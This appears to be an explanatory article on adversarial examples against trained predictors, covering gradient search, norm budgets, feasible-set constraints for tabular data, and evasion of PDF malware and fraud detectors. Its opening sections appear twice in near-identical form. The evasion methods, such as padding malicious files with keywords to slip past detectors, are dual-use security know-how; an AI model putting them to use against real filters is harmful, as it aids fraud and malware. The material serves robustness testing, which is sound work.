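# Worst-case inputs to a learned predictor and how gradient search finds them

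## What is an adversarial change to a predictor's inputs?

An adversarial change is a deliberate alteration to a trained model's input, meant to make the model return a wrong answer or one that suits the person making the change. The alteration is usually small, and the model itself stays the same. For example, a spammer might add a few harmless words to a message to get it past a filter. Someone might also shift the pixel values of a photograph, too slightly for people to notice, until an image classifier labels it an ostrich. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example, and the study of such attacks and defences against them adversarial machine learning.

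### The predictor and its two gradients

A predictor is a trained model f that takes measured quantities x and returns a forecast f(x) of an outcome y. The quantities x are called covariates, and machine-learning papers also call them features. They might be the words of an email, the pixels of an image, or the chemical measurements of a wine. The forecast may be a number, a class such as "spam", or a probability distribution over outcomes. A loss function L(f(x), y) measures how far the forecast is from the outcome. For numbers, a common choice is the squared error, (f(x) − y)².

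An example with two covariates is enough to show most of the ideas. Take the predictor

f(x) = −x₁ + 2x₂.

In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) simulated data with these two coefficients and attacked an instance whose predicted mean was −0.5. The input x = (0.5, 0) gives that prediction. If the outcome is 0, the squared loss is (−0.5 − 0)² = 0.25.

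A gradient lists how fast a quantity changes as each of its arguments changes. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, here the coefficients −1 and 2. It keeps the data fixed and adjusts the coefficients in the direction that lowers the loss. At the example point this gradient is 2 × (−0.5) × (0.5, 0) = (−0.5, 0), so a training step would raise the first coefficient from −1 towards zero and leave the second unchanged.

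An attacker holds the coefficients fixed and takes the gradient of the same loss with respect to the input x. This gradient is 2 × (−0.5) × (−1, 2) = (1, −2), so the loss grows fastest when x₁ rises and x₂ falls twice as quickly. For a neural network, computing the input gradient takes little extra computation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that backpropagation, the routine that computes training gradients, also yields the gradient for the input.

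### What the attacker optimises

Attackers cannot submit just anything. A spam message still has to sell the product, and a doctored photograph still has to pass for the original. Write X(x) for the feasible set, the inputs that the attacker may submit in place of x. The general problem is then to

maximise L(f(x′), y) over all x′ in X(x).

The x′ that solves this problem is the worst-case input. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026), for example, the attacker changes the history fed to a time-series forecaster in whatever direction raises the prediction error, and stops once a detection statistic crosses its alarm threshold.

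Some attackers want a particular answer and don't care about error as such. They pick a wanted prediction p and

minimise the distance between f(x′) and p over all x′ in X(x).

*Forecasting Fails* (2025) describes an attack meant to make an AI weather model predict a false weather event. The attack changes the model's initial conditions to minimise the squared difference between its forecast and the false event. With no limit on the size of the change, the attack produced a 24-hour temperature forecast that was closer to the attacker's target than to the weather that followed.

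The two objectives can require opposite changes to the same input. Arce and colleagues set the wanted prediction to 3. In the running example, the squared distance from the prediction of −0.5 to 3 is 12.25, and lowering x₁ and raising x₂ reduces it. An attacker who maximises the loss against the outcome 0 instead raises x₁ and lowers x₂, which moves the prediction further below zero. The worst direction at a given input therefore depends on the attacker's objective.

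People use the term "gradient descent attack" both when the attacker maximises a loss L and when the attacker minimises a loss to get a wanted prediction. The usual search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and returns to the feasible set after each. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes it as descent "on the negative loss function". Maximising L and minimising −L are the same problem, and people kept the name of the standard minimising algorithm. Many papers call an attack that seeks a wanted prediction "targeted". *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of the field, avoids that use of the word because security researchers also apply it to attacks on particular users or samples.

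An attacker can look for the smallest input change that pushes a classifier across its decision boundary. A numerical forecast has no such boundary, and nearly every input change moves it a little, so someone has to decide how much movement counts. *Fre-CW* (2025), which attacks time-series forecasters, therefore caps the size of the change and searches for the most harmful change within that cap. Biggio and Roli recommend a cap for classifiers too when the purpose is a security test, and I think they are right.

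## What is an adversarial change to a predictor's inputs?

An adversarial change is a deliberate alteration to a trained model's input, intended to make the model return a wrong answer or one that suits the person making the change. The alteration is usually small, and the model itself does not change. For example, a spammer might add a few harmless words to a message to get it past a filter. Someone might also alter the pixel values of a photograph, too slightly for people to notice, so that an image classifier labels it an ostrich. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example, and they call the study of such attacks and defences against them adversarial machine learning.

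### The predictor and its two gradients

A predictor is a trained model f that takes in measured quantities x and returns a forecast f(x) of an outcome y. The quantities x are called covariates, and machine-learning papers also call them features. They might be the words of an email, the pixels of an image, or the chemical measurements of a wine. The forecast may be a number, a class such as "spam", or a probability distribution over outcomes. A loss function L(f(x), y) measures how far the forecast is from the outcome. For numbers, a common choice is the squared error, (f(x) − y)².

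An example with two covariates is enough to show most of the ideas. Take the predictor

f(x) = −x₁ + 2x₂.

In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) simulated data with these two coefficients and attacked an instance whose predicted mean was −0.5. The input x = (0.5, 0) gives that prediction. If the outcome is 0, the squared loss is (−0.5 − 0)² = 0.25.

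A gradient lists how fast a quantity changes as each of its arguments changes. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, which here are the coefficients −1 and 2. The training algorithm keeps the data fixed and adjusts the coefficients slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. At the example point, this gradient is 2 × (−0.5) × (0.5, 0) = (−0.5, 0), so a training step would raise the first coefficient from −1 towards zero and leave the second unchanged.

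An attacker holds the coefficients fixed and takes the gradient of the same loss with respect to the input x. The result is 2 × (−0.5) × (−1, 2) = (1, −2), so the loss grows fastest when x₁ rises and x₂ falls twice as quickly. For a neural network, this takes little extra computation because backpropagation, the routine that computes training gradients, also yields the gradient for the input, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014).

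### What the attacker optimises

Attackers cannot submit just anything. A spam message still has to sell the product, and a doctored photograph still has to pass for the original. Write X(x) for the feasible set, the inputs that the attacker may submit in place of x. The general problem is then to

maximise L(f(x′), y) over all x′ in X(x).

The x′ that solves this problem is the worst-case input. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) describes an attack on a time-series forecaster. The attacker changes the input in whatever direction raises the prediction error, and stops once a detection statistic crosses its alarm threshold.

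Some attackers want a particular answer and do not care about error as such. They pick a wanted prediction p and

minimise the distance between f(x′) and p over all x′ in X(x).

*Forecasting Fails* (2025) describes an attack that aims to make an AI weather model predict a false weather event. The attack changes the model's initial conditions to minimise the squared difference between its forecast and the false event. With no limit on the size of the change, the resulting 24-hour temperature forecast was closer to the attacker's target than to the true conditions.

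The two objectives can require opposite changes to the same input. Arce and colleagues set the wanted prediction to 3. In the running example, the squared distance from −0.5 to 3 is 12.25, and lowering x₁ and raising x₂ reduces it. An attacker who maximises the loss against the outcome 0 instead raises x₁ and lowers x₂, which pushes the prediction further below zero. The worst direction at a given input therefore depends on the attacker's objective.

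People use "gradient descent attack" both for attacks that minimise the loss on a wanted prediction, where "descent" is literally right, and for attacks that maximise a loss, where the attacker is climbing. The usual search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and returns to the feasible set after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe it as descent "on the negative loss function". Maximising L is the same problem as minimising −L, and the search kept the name of the standard minimising algorithm.

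An attacker of a classifier can look for the smallest input change that crosses the decision boundary. A numerical forecast has no such boundary, and nearly every input change moves it a little, so someone has to decide how much movement counts. *Fre-CW* (2025), which attacks time-series forecasters, therefore caps the size of the input change. In *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field, Biggio and Roli prefer a cap for classifiers too when the purpose is to test security. An attacker who can change the input further has no reason to stop just past the boundary, where a slight adjustment of the threshold would undo the attack.

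### How large is a change?

The cap is the attacker's budget, ε, and it means nothing without a rule for measuring distance. Three rules, or norms, cover most of the literature. For a change δ = x′ − x:

- the L1 norm adds up the absolute changes in all covariates;
- the L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of squares;
- the L∞ norm ("L-infinity") is the largest change in any single covariate.

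The change (0.3, −0.4) thus has size 0.7 in L1, 0.5 in L2 and 0.4 in L∞.

With two covariates, each budget can be drawn as a shape centred on the original input, with x₁ running across and x₂ running up. The inputs within L2 distance ε fill a disc of radius ε. Under L∞ they fill a square with sides of length 2ε, parallel to the axes. Under L1 they fill a diamond whose corners lie directly above, below, left and right of the centre, each at distance ε. The diamond fits inside the disc and the disc inside the square, so the same ε gives an attacker the most room under L∞ and the least under L1.

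At a corner of the L1 diamond only one covariate has changed, while at a corner of the L∞ square both have changed by the full amount. Attacks under an L1 budget therefore tend to alter a few covariates a lot, and attacks under an L∞ budget tend to alter all of them slightly. Biggio and Roli note that on images, L1 attacks leave scattered specks like salt and pepper, whereas L2 and L∞ attacks spread a faint blur over the whole picture.

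### Many small changes, chosen or random

Goodfellow and colleagues explained why a small change to each input can greatly shift a linear predictor's output when there are many inputs. If each covariate changes by ε, up where its coefficient is positive and down where it is negative, all the changes raise the prediction, by a total of ε times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. With n covariates and coefficients of average absolute size m, this total is εmn, so it grows with n even though the L∞ size of the change stays ε.

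If every coefficient has size 0.5 and ε is 0.01, changing two covariates can shift the prediction by up to 0.01, while changing all 784 pixels in a small greyscale image of a digit can shift it by up to 3.92.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier (logistic regression) that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. Changing each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the error rate to 99%. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits.

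Random noise of the same size moves the prediction far less, because the effects of the individual changes mostly cancel. If the sign of each of the 784 changes of 0.01 is chosen at random, the typical shift in the prediction falls from 3.92 to about 0.14, a factor of 28 (the square root of 784). The gap is modest when there are few covariates. In the running example, a change of L2 length 0.2 can move the prediction by at most 0.2 × √5, or about 0.45. A change of that length in a random direction typically moves it by about 0.32, and half the time in the direction the attacker does not want.

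Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that for a linear classifier with d covariates, noise in a random direction has to be about √d times as long as the worst-case change to alter the label. The result carries over to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundary curves only gently. They also studied attackers who can search for the best change only within a randomly chosen subspace. If that subspace has 1% of the dimensions, the attacker needs a change about ten times as long as the worst-case change. On a large image that may still be too small to see, so mostly random noise can still be dangerous if an attacker controls a small part of it.

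Experiments on neural networks show the same gap. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, altered images of handwritten digits until a small network misclassified every one, with an average distortion of 0.058 per pixel. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors. At 0.3, the noise caused errors on 5% of the images. Testing a predictor with random noise therefore gives very little information about how accurate it will be on inputs that someone has deliberately altered to cause errors.

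The linear argument holds for linear predictors, but it is at best part of the explanation for the failures of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues thought it explained those failures too, because networks are "too linear to resist linear adversarial perturbation". The success of their one-step attack, which treats the loss as linear around the input, supported this view but did not prove it. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption directly and found that an input and its adversarial counterpart usually fell in different linear regions of the network, and that the network was markedly less linear along the attack direction than along random ones.

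### What the attacker can touch, and what the attacker knows

The changes described so far all happen after training. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides attacks by the stage at which they occur. In an evasion attack, the attacker modifies the inputs of a deployed model, as when a spammer rewords a message to get past a filter. In a poisoning attack, the attacker interferes with training by inserting or modifying training examples or by tampering with the model's parameters. For example, a spammer might get thousands of spam messages into the training set under the label "legitimate", and the filter would then misclassify even messages that the spammer never touched. A search over x′ with f held constant looks only for evasion attacks.

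Attackers also differ in what they know. In the guide's terms, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about the system but may be able to send queries and read the answers. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but researchers assume it because a developer who wants to know the worst case should not count on the attacker's ignorance.

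An attacker's ignorance of a model may not protect it much, because the attacker can train a stand-in model on similar data, find a damaging input for that model, and submit it to the real one. Arce and colleagues tested this with an imagined winery that reports slightly altered chemical measurements to push a neural network's valuation of its wine to 3. With an L2 budget of 0.5, the white-box attack reached the target, and an attacker who had the data but not the network's architecture came very close. An attacker with a third of the training data missed by 0.73, and one who knew only the seven least informative of the eleven covariates missed by 1.36. The test covered only one small network and one dataset, but it suggests that knowing the informative covariates helps an attacker much more than knowing the architecture.

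### Early history

Biggio and Roli trace the field back to spam filtering in 2004. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described a game between a filter and a spammer who incurs a penalty for each feature changed, and worked out which changes get a message through with the smallest total penalty. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek) soon found that attackers who could send test messages to a filter needed 30 well-chosen words to get half of the blocked spam past it. Words drawn at random from a dictionary made a message look more like spam. These filters were linear and added up one weight per word. For some years many researchers hoped that nonlinear models would be harder to fool. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) showed that nonlinear models could also be fooled, by following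 the gradient of the classifier's score.

Szegedy and colleagues arrived at much the same place that year from a different starting point. They were trying to understand what image networks had learned, found that barely visible changes could overturn the classification, and coined the term "adversarial examples". The fast one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues followed in 2014. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues put attack and defence into a single formula, of a type that they trace to the statistician Abraham Wald:

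choose parameters θ to minimise the average, over the data, of max L(f_θ(x′), y), where x′ ranges over X(x).

The attacker tries to solve the inner maximisation, and the developer tries to solve the outer minimisation. Adversarial training is the developer's approach of fitting the model to attacked inputs.

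## Which changes to the input are allowed?

The feasible set X(x) represents all of a test's assumptions about the attacker's powers: which covariates the attacker can change, by how much, and which combinations would reveal the attack. A result holds only for the set used to compute it, so "the classifier is 60% accurate under attack" means little unless we know what the attacks could change.

If one feasible set lies inside another, the worst-case loss over the larger set is at least as high, because the attacker can still pick anything in the smaller one. Adding a constraint therefore cannot raise the worst-case loss. The running example shows how much the choice of set matters. The predictor is −x₁ + 2x₂, the input is (0.5, 0), the outcome is 0, and the loss before any attack is 0.25. The attacker maximizes the loss with a budget of 0.2.

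| Feasible set | Worst-case input | Prediction | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ distance at most 0.2 | (0.7, −0.2) | −1.1 | 1.21 |
| L2 distance at most 0.2 | (0.59, −0.18) | −0.95 | 0.90 |
| L1 distance at most 0.2 | (0.5, −0.2) | −0.9 | 0.81 |
| L∞ at most 0.2, x₁ fixed | (0.5, −0.2) | −0.9 | 0.81 |
| L∞ at most 0.2, no covariate may fall | (0.7, 0) | −0.7 | 0.49 |
| L∞ at most 0.2, x₁ must stay 0.5 above x₂ | (0.3, −0.2) | −0.7 | 0.49 |

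In the last row, the attacker lowers x₁, although raising it would increase the loss if x₂ were held fixed. This happens because the constraint ties x₁ to x₂, and x₂ has the larger coefficient. Someone who left out this constraint would get both the size of the damage and the direction of the attack wrong.

### Norm balls

The first three sets in the table are norm balls, which contain every input within distance ε of the original. The attacker moves both covariates by the full 0.2 under L∞, only x₂ under L1, and each in proportion to its coefficient under L2.

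For a linear predictor, the largest shift in the prediction per unit of budget is the dual norm of the coefficients. With coefficients −1 and 2, it is 3 under L∞ (the sum of their absolute values), √5 under L2 (their straight-line length) and 2 under L1 (the larger absolute value). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, derives the same rule for neural networks, with the input gradient in place of the coefficients. The rule is only approximate for these networks because the gradient changes as the input moves.

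Norm balls came into wide use through work on images. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) explain in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* that researchers assume a small enough change leaves an image looking the same to a person, so its correct label stays the same. Some researchers have looked for norms that suit images better. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) mentions work that uses an exponent of 1.5, between L1 and L2, as a compromise between changing few pixels and changing them smoothly.

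### The same budget in different units

Suppose a lender's model uses annual income, with a standard deviation of $30,000, and the debt-to-income ratio, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The attacker has an L∞ budget of 0.5. On the raw variables, income can change by up to 50 cents, while the debt ratio can go from 0.2 to 0.7. If the lender first standardises the variables, dividing each by its standard deviation, the same budget allows a change of up to $15,000 in income and only 0.05 in the debt ratio.

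The choice of units can also change which covariate the attacker perturbs. In the running example, an attacker with an L1 budget of 0.2 uses all of it on x₂ and shifts the prediction by 0.4. Recording x₂ in hundredths makes its values 100 times as large and its coefficient 0.02, without changing the predictions. Using the budget on x₂ now shifts the prediction by only 0.004, so the attacker uses it on x₁ instead, which gives a shift of 0.2.

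A limit on changes to the input can have no effect if someone rescales the data but not the limit. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Biggio and colleagues limited the total change in an image to 5,000 grey levels. They had divided the pixel values by 255, so they divided the limit by 255 too and got 19.6. A limit of 5,000 on the rescaled pixels would have ruled out nothing, because 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1 can change by at most 784 in total.

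Standardising is a sensible default, but it does not make a budget realistic. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which tests attacks on network-intrusion detectors, acknowledges that a budget of 0.5 standard deviations may be unrealistic for some network features. A few huge transfers can make the standard deviation of a byte count so large that half of it exceeds all the traffic in a typical connection. For rare yes/no covariates, the same budget can be too strict. If 1% of cases have the value 1, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so switching from 0 to 1 is a change of ten standard deviations. A budget of 0.5 forbids that switch, even if an attacker could make it by ticking a box.

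### Constraints on covariates

An attacker cannot change some covariates. A borrower can misstate their income but cannot edit the credit bureau's records. Other covariates have a limited range. A pixel has a darkest and a brightest value, and a standard network packet holds at most 1,500 bytes. Others can move in only one direction. The botnet data that Simonetto and colleagues attacked come with a rule that the attacker cannot reduce the number of connections.

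Whole numbers need separate treatment because a gradient step can turn 3 login attempts into 5.7. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) describes rounding towards the original value, so 5.7 becomes 5. Rounding to 6 could take the input outside its permitted range.

A categorical input is usually one-hot encoded, meaning that each category has its own column, which holds 1 if the category applies and 0 otherwise. A gradient search treats these columns as ordinary numbers, so it can produce a payment card that is 0.6 Visa and 0.4 Mastercard. The usual fix is to set the largest entry to 1 and the others to 0.

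Relations tie several covariates together. In a dataset of web addresses used to train phishing detectors, the host name cannot be longer than the whole address, and an address that contains "http" must also contain a slash. In loan data, the monthly instalment follows from the amount A, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months t:

instalment = A × r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1).

A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of $332.14. An applicant who changes the amount to $9,000 must also change the instalment to $298.93 to keep the record consistent. A search that ignores an equation like this will almost never satisfy it by luck, whereas a search that ignores an inequality, such as the rule about host names, may still satisfy it most of the time.

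Attackers have two main ways to respect such rules during the search. They can subtract a penalty from their objective for each violation, as in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025), or repair the input after each step, for example by recomputing the instalment. If no expert has written the rules down, an algorithm can look for them in the data. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) describes CaFA, an attack that mines the data for values that must not occur together, then uses a logic solver to check and repair each adversarial example. Mined rules may forbid a combination that is missing from the data only because it is rare, and an attacker may want to use that combination.

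### Malicious PDF files

Biggio and colleagues limited the allowed changes in their 2013 attack on malware detectors. Their classifier gives each file a score g(x), positive for malicious files and negative for legitimate ones. The attacker starts from a malicious file x⁰ and lowers the score as far as possible while staying within a distance d_max of x⁰. The distance should reflect the attacker's effort. In spam filtering, for instance, d_max could be the number of words a spammer can change before the message loses its meaning.

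A low score is not always reliable. The search can wander into regions with no training data, where nothing in training pinned the score down. An attacker working from a stand-in model has particular reason to worry, since the real model may behave quite differently there. The researchers therefore added a term that rewards closeness to known legitimate samples x₁, …, xₙ:

minimise g(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ k((x − xᵢ)/h), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max.

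The function k is large when x is close to xᵢ and shrinks with distance, at a rate set by h. The weight λ sets how much importance the attacker gives to resembling legitimate data. This density term doesn't change the feasible set, but it favors the points in it that are closer to legitimate data. In the experiment on digits, the attacker tried to make a classifier label a 3 as a 7. With λ = 0, the attack succeeded with an image that looked little like a 7. With λ = 10, the score fell more slowly, and the final image looked like a mixture of the two digits.

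For PDF files, the covariates were counts of about 100 keywords that mark the kinds of object embedded in a file. Removing an object can corrupt the file, but adding one is easy because the format lets anyone append a new version to an existing document. The attacker could therefore only raise counts, and the L1 distance was the number of added keywords.

The counts are whole numbers, so the search could not follow the gradient exactly, and trying every neighbouring vector would take too many evaluations. The researchers proposed moving to the neighbour whose change best matches the gradient's direction, provided the move lowers the objective. Against a linear classifier, this amounts to adding the same keyword repeatedly until its count reaches the cap of 100, then adding the next most useful one.

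The researchers used 500 malicious and 500 legitimate files and set each detector to wrongly flag 0.5% of the legitimate ones. Adding five to ten keywords was enough to get almost every malicious file past a linear support vector machine, a standard type of classifier. Nonlinear support vector machines took more added keywords to evade. Neural networks seemed much safer than either, but only when λ was 0. Their scores were almost flat far from the decision boundary, so the gradient there was close to zero and the search stalled. With λ = 500, many more files got past the networks, so much of their apparent safety had come from a weak search. The density term made the attack on the linear classifier less effective because it led the search along a less direct path. Attackers who trained a substitute model on 100 files did nearly as well as those who knew the real model.

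### The vector and the object behind it

A model takes a vector of numbers as input, but the attacker has to submit a file, a message or a loan application. In the PDF experiment, it is easy to turn a change in the vector into a change in the file. The attacker inserts comments to raise the count of the keyword /Comment and adds pages to raise the count of /PageLayout.

A vector of covariates can satisfy every constraint on a list and still correspond to no possible input, because the list rules out only the impossibilities its author thought of. Suppose a model's covariates count pairs of neighbouring letters in a text. A vector that records "th" three times and no pair beginning with "h" satisfies every range and whole-number rule, but no text has these counts. Three occurrences of "th" need three h's, and at most one of them can be the last letter of the text, so the others must each begin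 a pair.

Even if an altered input corresponds to a real object, that object can be useless to the attacker, such as a PDF that passes the filter but no longer contains a working exploit. Attackers also don't always control the input vector directly. A bank may compute some covariates from an applicant's answers using formulas the applicant has never seen, so changing one answer can change several covariates at once.

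Biggio and colleagues suggested that the attacker edit the real file at each step, choosing the edit that brings the file's feature vector closest to where the gradient step would have landed. Every candidate is then a real file, but the search can reach only files that the available edits can produce.

### Tests on tabular data

Simonetto and colleagues used these ideas to build an attack on models for tabular data (rows and columns, such as loan records). Their Constrained Adaptive Attack first runs a gradient search that penalises and repairs violations of the constraints, then runs a slower evolutionary search if the first one fails. They allowed an L2 change of up to 0.5 and attacked only inputs that the model had classified correctly and that someone might want misclassified, such as phishing addresses. On these addresses, an earlier gradient attack with constraints lowered one network's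 accuracy from 93.6% to 91.9%, while the new attack lowered it to 8.9%.

The same researchers then built a benchmark. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *TabularBench*, compared attacks that respect the constraints with attacks that ignore them. An invalid input counted as a failed attack, on the assumption that a monitoring system would reject it. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent, for networks with ordinary training:

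| Task and type of network | No attack | Constraints ignored | Constraints respected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses, TabTransformer | 93.6 | 82.5 | 8.9 |
| Phishing addresses, STG | 93.3 | 59.6 | 58.0 |
| Loans, RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0.0 |
| Botnet traffic, TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 |
| Botnet traffic, STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |

A valid attack exists for every loan application that the RLN network classified correctly, but a lender who tested the network with the unconstrained attack would conclude that it was perfectly safe. The unconstrained search presumably found many misclassified inputs, but none that obeyed the rules.

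In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested how much it matters when the constraints are applied. They attacked a neural network that predicts loan defaults, using an L∞ budget of 0.1. When they ran an unconstrained attack and discarded the invalid results, an average of 3.7 successful attacks remained. The average rose to 2,071 when they recomputed the instalment after every step, and to 2,832.3 when they also froze the fields that a borrower cannot change. Filtering afterwards made the model look almost undamaged. Its area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well it ranks risky loans above safe ones, was 0.306, compared with 0.308 without an attack and 0.105 under the constrained attacks.

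Freezing fields produced more successes, even though it shrinks the feasible set. Each search changed roughly 2,830 predictions, but without the freeze, about a quarter of the altered records broke some other rule. Freezing the fields removed these violations.

On a dataset of online card transactions, freezing fields had the opposite effect. Valid successes rose from 0 to 93.7 when the attack repaired the categories, and fell to 4.3 when it could no longer change the fields outside a fraudster's control. The model relied mostly on those fields. A predictor's exposure depends heavily on whether the attacker can change the informative covariates.

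However, a budget of ε = 0.1 lets an entry of 1 in a one-hot group fall only to 0.9 and an entry of 0 rise only to 0.1, so the repair always restores the original category. After the repair, the attacks had changed only the numerical fields, so the results do not cover a fraudster who uses a different type of card.

Ignoring constraints can also make a model look weaker than it is if nobody checks whether the attacks are valid. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) attacked a network-intrusion detector with HopSkipJump, a method that needs only the model's predicted labels. With no constraints, the attack changed 81.8% of the predictions, but columns that should hold 0 or 1 reached values as high as 247,739. Rounding the altered inputs to valid categories and whole numbers cut the rate to 42.9%.

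The researchers also offer a formula that discounts implausible inputs, which cuts the 81.8% to 0.12%. The lower figure measures how well the attack works and isn't evidence that the model is safe. Another method, A2PM, which takes the categories and permitted ranges as settings, changed 89.2% of the predictions with plausible inputs. It changed more predictions than the unconstrained attack while choosing from a smaller set of inputs, so the unconstrained search must have missed many bad inputs available to it.

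### Sets that follow the structure of the data

Constraints cut pieces out of a norm ball. Another approach is to change the shape of the ball itself. Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026), in *Frame the adversary*, did this for images. They describe a change to an image by how strongly it matches each of a large collection of small wave patterns, which differ in position, frequency and orientation. The patterns overlap, so the researchers give less weight to those that largely duplicate others. The permitted changes δ are those with

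δᵀMδ ≤ ε²,

where the matrix M comes from the patterns and their weights. If M were the identity matrix, this would be an ordinary L2 ball. With their M it is an ellipsoid, which is long in some directions and short in others. A change can therefore be large if it follows certain patterns and must be small if it follows others.

The attacks succeeded about as often as AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks within an L∞ ball, on the model used to create them, but much more often on models that the attacker had not seen. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they fooled other ordinarily trained models 74.5% of the time on average, compared with 33.6% for AutoAttack. Against models with defences, the figures were 63.4% and 30.9%.

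It is hard to tell how much of this gain comes from the shape, because no single size limit applies to both an ellipsoid and an L∞ ball. The researchers chose ε so that the two sets had equal volume, but in high dimensions sets of equal volume can allow very different changes. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a round ball with the same volume as the L∞ ball would let a single colour value change by about 188ε, whereas the L∞ ball allows only ε. The researchers also report that their altered images stay closer to the originals on a standard measure of visual similarity, but only for example images. The results make a good case that norm-ball attacks miss weaknesses that many models share, but they do not show that the new set is a fairer test when the changes are equally visible.

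### The case against norm balls

Few real attackers stay inside a small norm ball. Someone writing a malicious PDF needs the exploit to run and the filter to let the file through, but does not need its keyword counts to resemble those of an earlier version. Money, access and the risk of getting caught limit a fraudster, and L∞ distance measures none of these. Zeng and colleagues describe their budget as a stress test that leaves out the attacker's costs. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025), on credit and fraud models, also stresses the need for realistic feasibility checks. Outside images, there is little evidence that distance measures even what a human reviewer would notice. Simonetto and colleagues found several proposed measures for tabular data but no test of any of them against human judgement, and chose L2 because it was well established.

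Defenders of norm balls can accept these objections and still argue that a common standard is useful. *From Approximation to Emergence* accepts that norms are imperfect models of human perception, but points out that each one defines exactly what the attacker may do. Two laboratories that test image classifiers with the same norm and the same ε can therefore compare their results, which isn't possible for two banks that each write their own list of constraints. A proof that a predictor withstands every input in a norm ball also guarantees that it withstands every constrained attacker who stays inside the ball.

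For tabular data, the evidence suggests that norm-ball scores are a poor way to compare models. *TabularBench* covers more than 200 models, and among those with ordinary training, accuracy under unconstrained attacks had no relation to accuracy under constrained ones. A relation appeared after adversarial training with added synthetic data, but only for three of the five types of network. A bank that picked its model by the norm-ball score could easily pick a bad one. A norm ball can support a sound guarantee, but this requires a proof, and a failed search for an attack is not a proof. The guarantee also does not cover a malware author who adds fifty keywords when the ball allows ten. Norm balls remain useful for comparing a new method with published results. Someone who wants to know whether a particular system is safe should list what an attacker could change in it and search that set.

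## Under which outcomes does the attacker measure the loss?

An attacker who replaces x with x′ has to choose which outcome to compare with the new forecast f(x′). Write q for a probability distribution over outcomes. The attacker's objective is the average loss

J(x′) = E[L(f(x′), y)], where y follows q.

Three choices of q are common:

- With a kept outcome, q describes the outcome at the original input x, although the input has moved. The attacker maximises J.
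- With redrawn outcomes, q is the true distribution of y at x′, so it changes as x′ changes. The attacker maximises J.
- With a target distribution, q is the forecast that the attacker would like the model to give, whether or not it is true. The attacker minimises J.

A predictor that makes errors when the original outcome is kept can make none when the outcome is redrawn for the changed input. Suppose grain is worth exactly $2 a kilogram and f(x) = 2x forecasts the value of a bag from the weight x on its label. A bag holds 1 kg, and the seller can change x by at most 0.1. If the seller prints 1.1 kg on the label without adding grain, the forecast is $2.20 but the bag is worth $2.00, an error of $0.20. If the seller adds 100 grams of grain and labels the bag correctly, the forecast and the value are both $2.20, so the error is zero, as it is for every other accurate label.

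Another predictor always answers $2, regardless of the label. For the same bag, its worst error is zero if the outcome is kept and 0.20 if it is redrawn. With the same bag and budget, each predictor looks perfect under one choice and flawed under the other.

### Squared loss

Let m be the mean of q and v its variance. The error splits into two parts:

f(x′) − y = (f(x′) − m) + (m − y).

Squaring this gives (f(x′) − m)², a cross term 2(f(x′) − m)(m − y), and (m − y)². On average over q, the cross term vanishes because m − y averages to zero, and the last term equals the variance. Hence

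J(x′) = (f(x′) − m)² + v.

If q is fixed, v is constant, so only the mean of q affects the search. The running example used an outcome of exactly 0. Suppose the outcome instead follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the noise level in the simulation by Arce and colleagues. With an L2 budget of 0.2, the worst-case loss rises from 0.90 to 1.90, but the worst-case input remains (0.59, −0.18).

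If the outcome is kept, the loss an attacker can cause still depends on whether the attacker has seen y. Suppose a bag labelled x is worth $1 more or $1 less than 2x, with equal probability. A seller who doesn't know the bag's value can only move the forecast 0.2 away from the mean, for an expected squared loss of 0.04 + 1 = 1.04. A seller who knows the value of a 1 kg bag prints 1.1 on it if it is worth $1 and 0.9 if it is worth $3. In both cases the error is 1.2 and the squared loss is 1.44.

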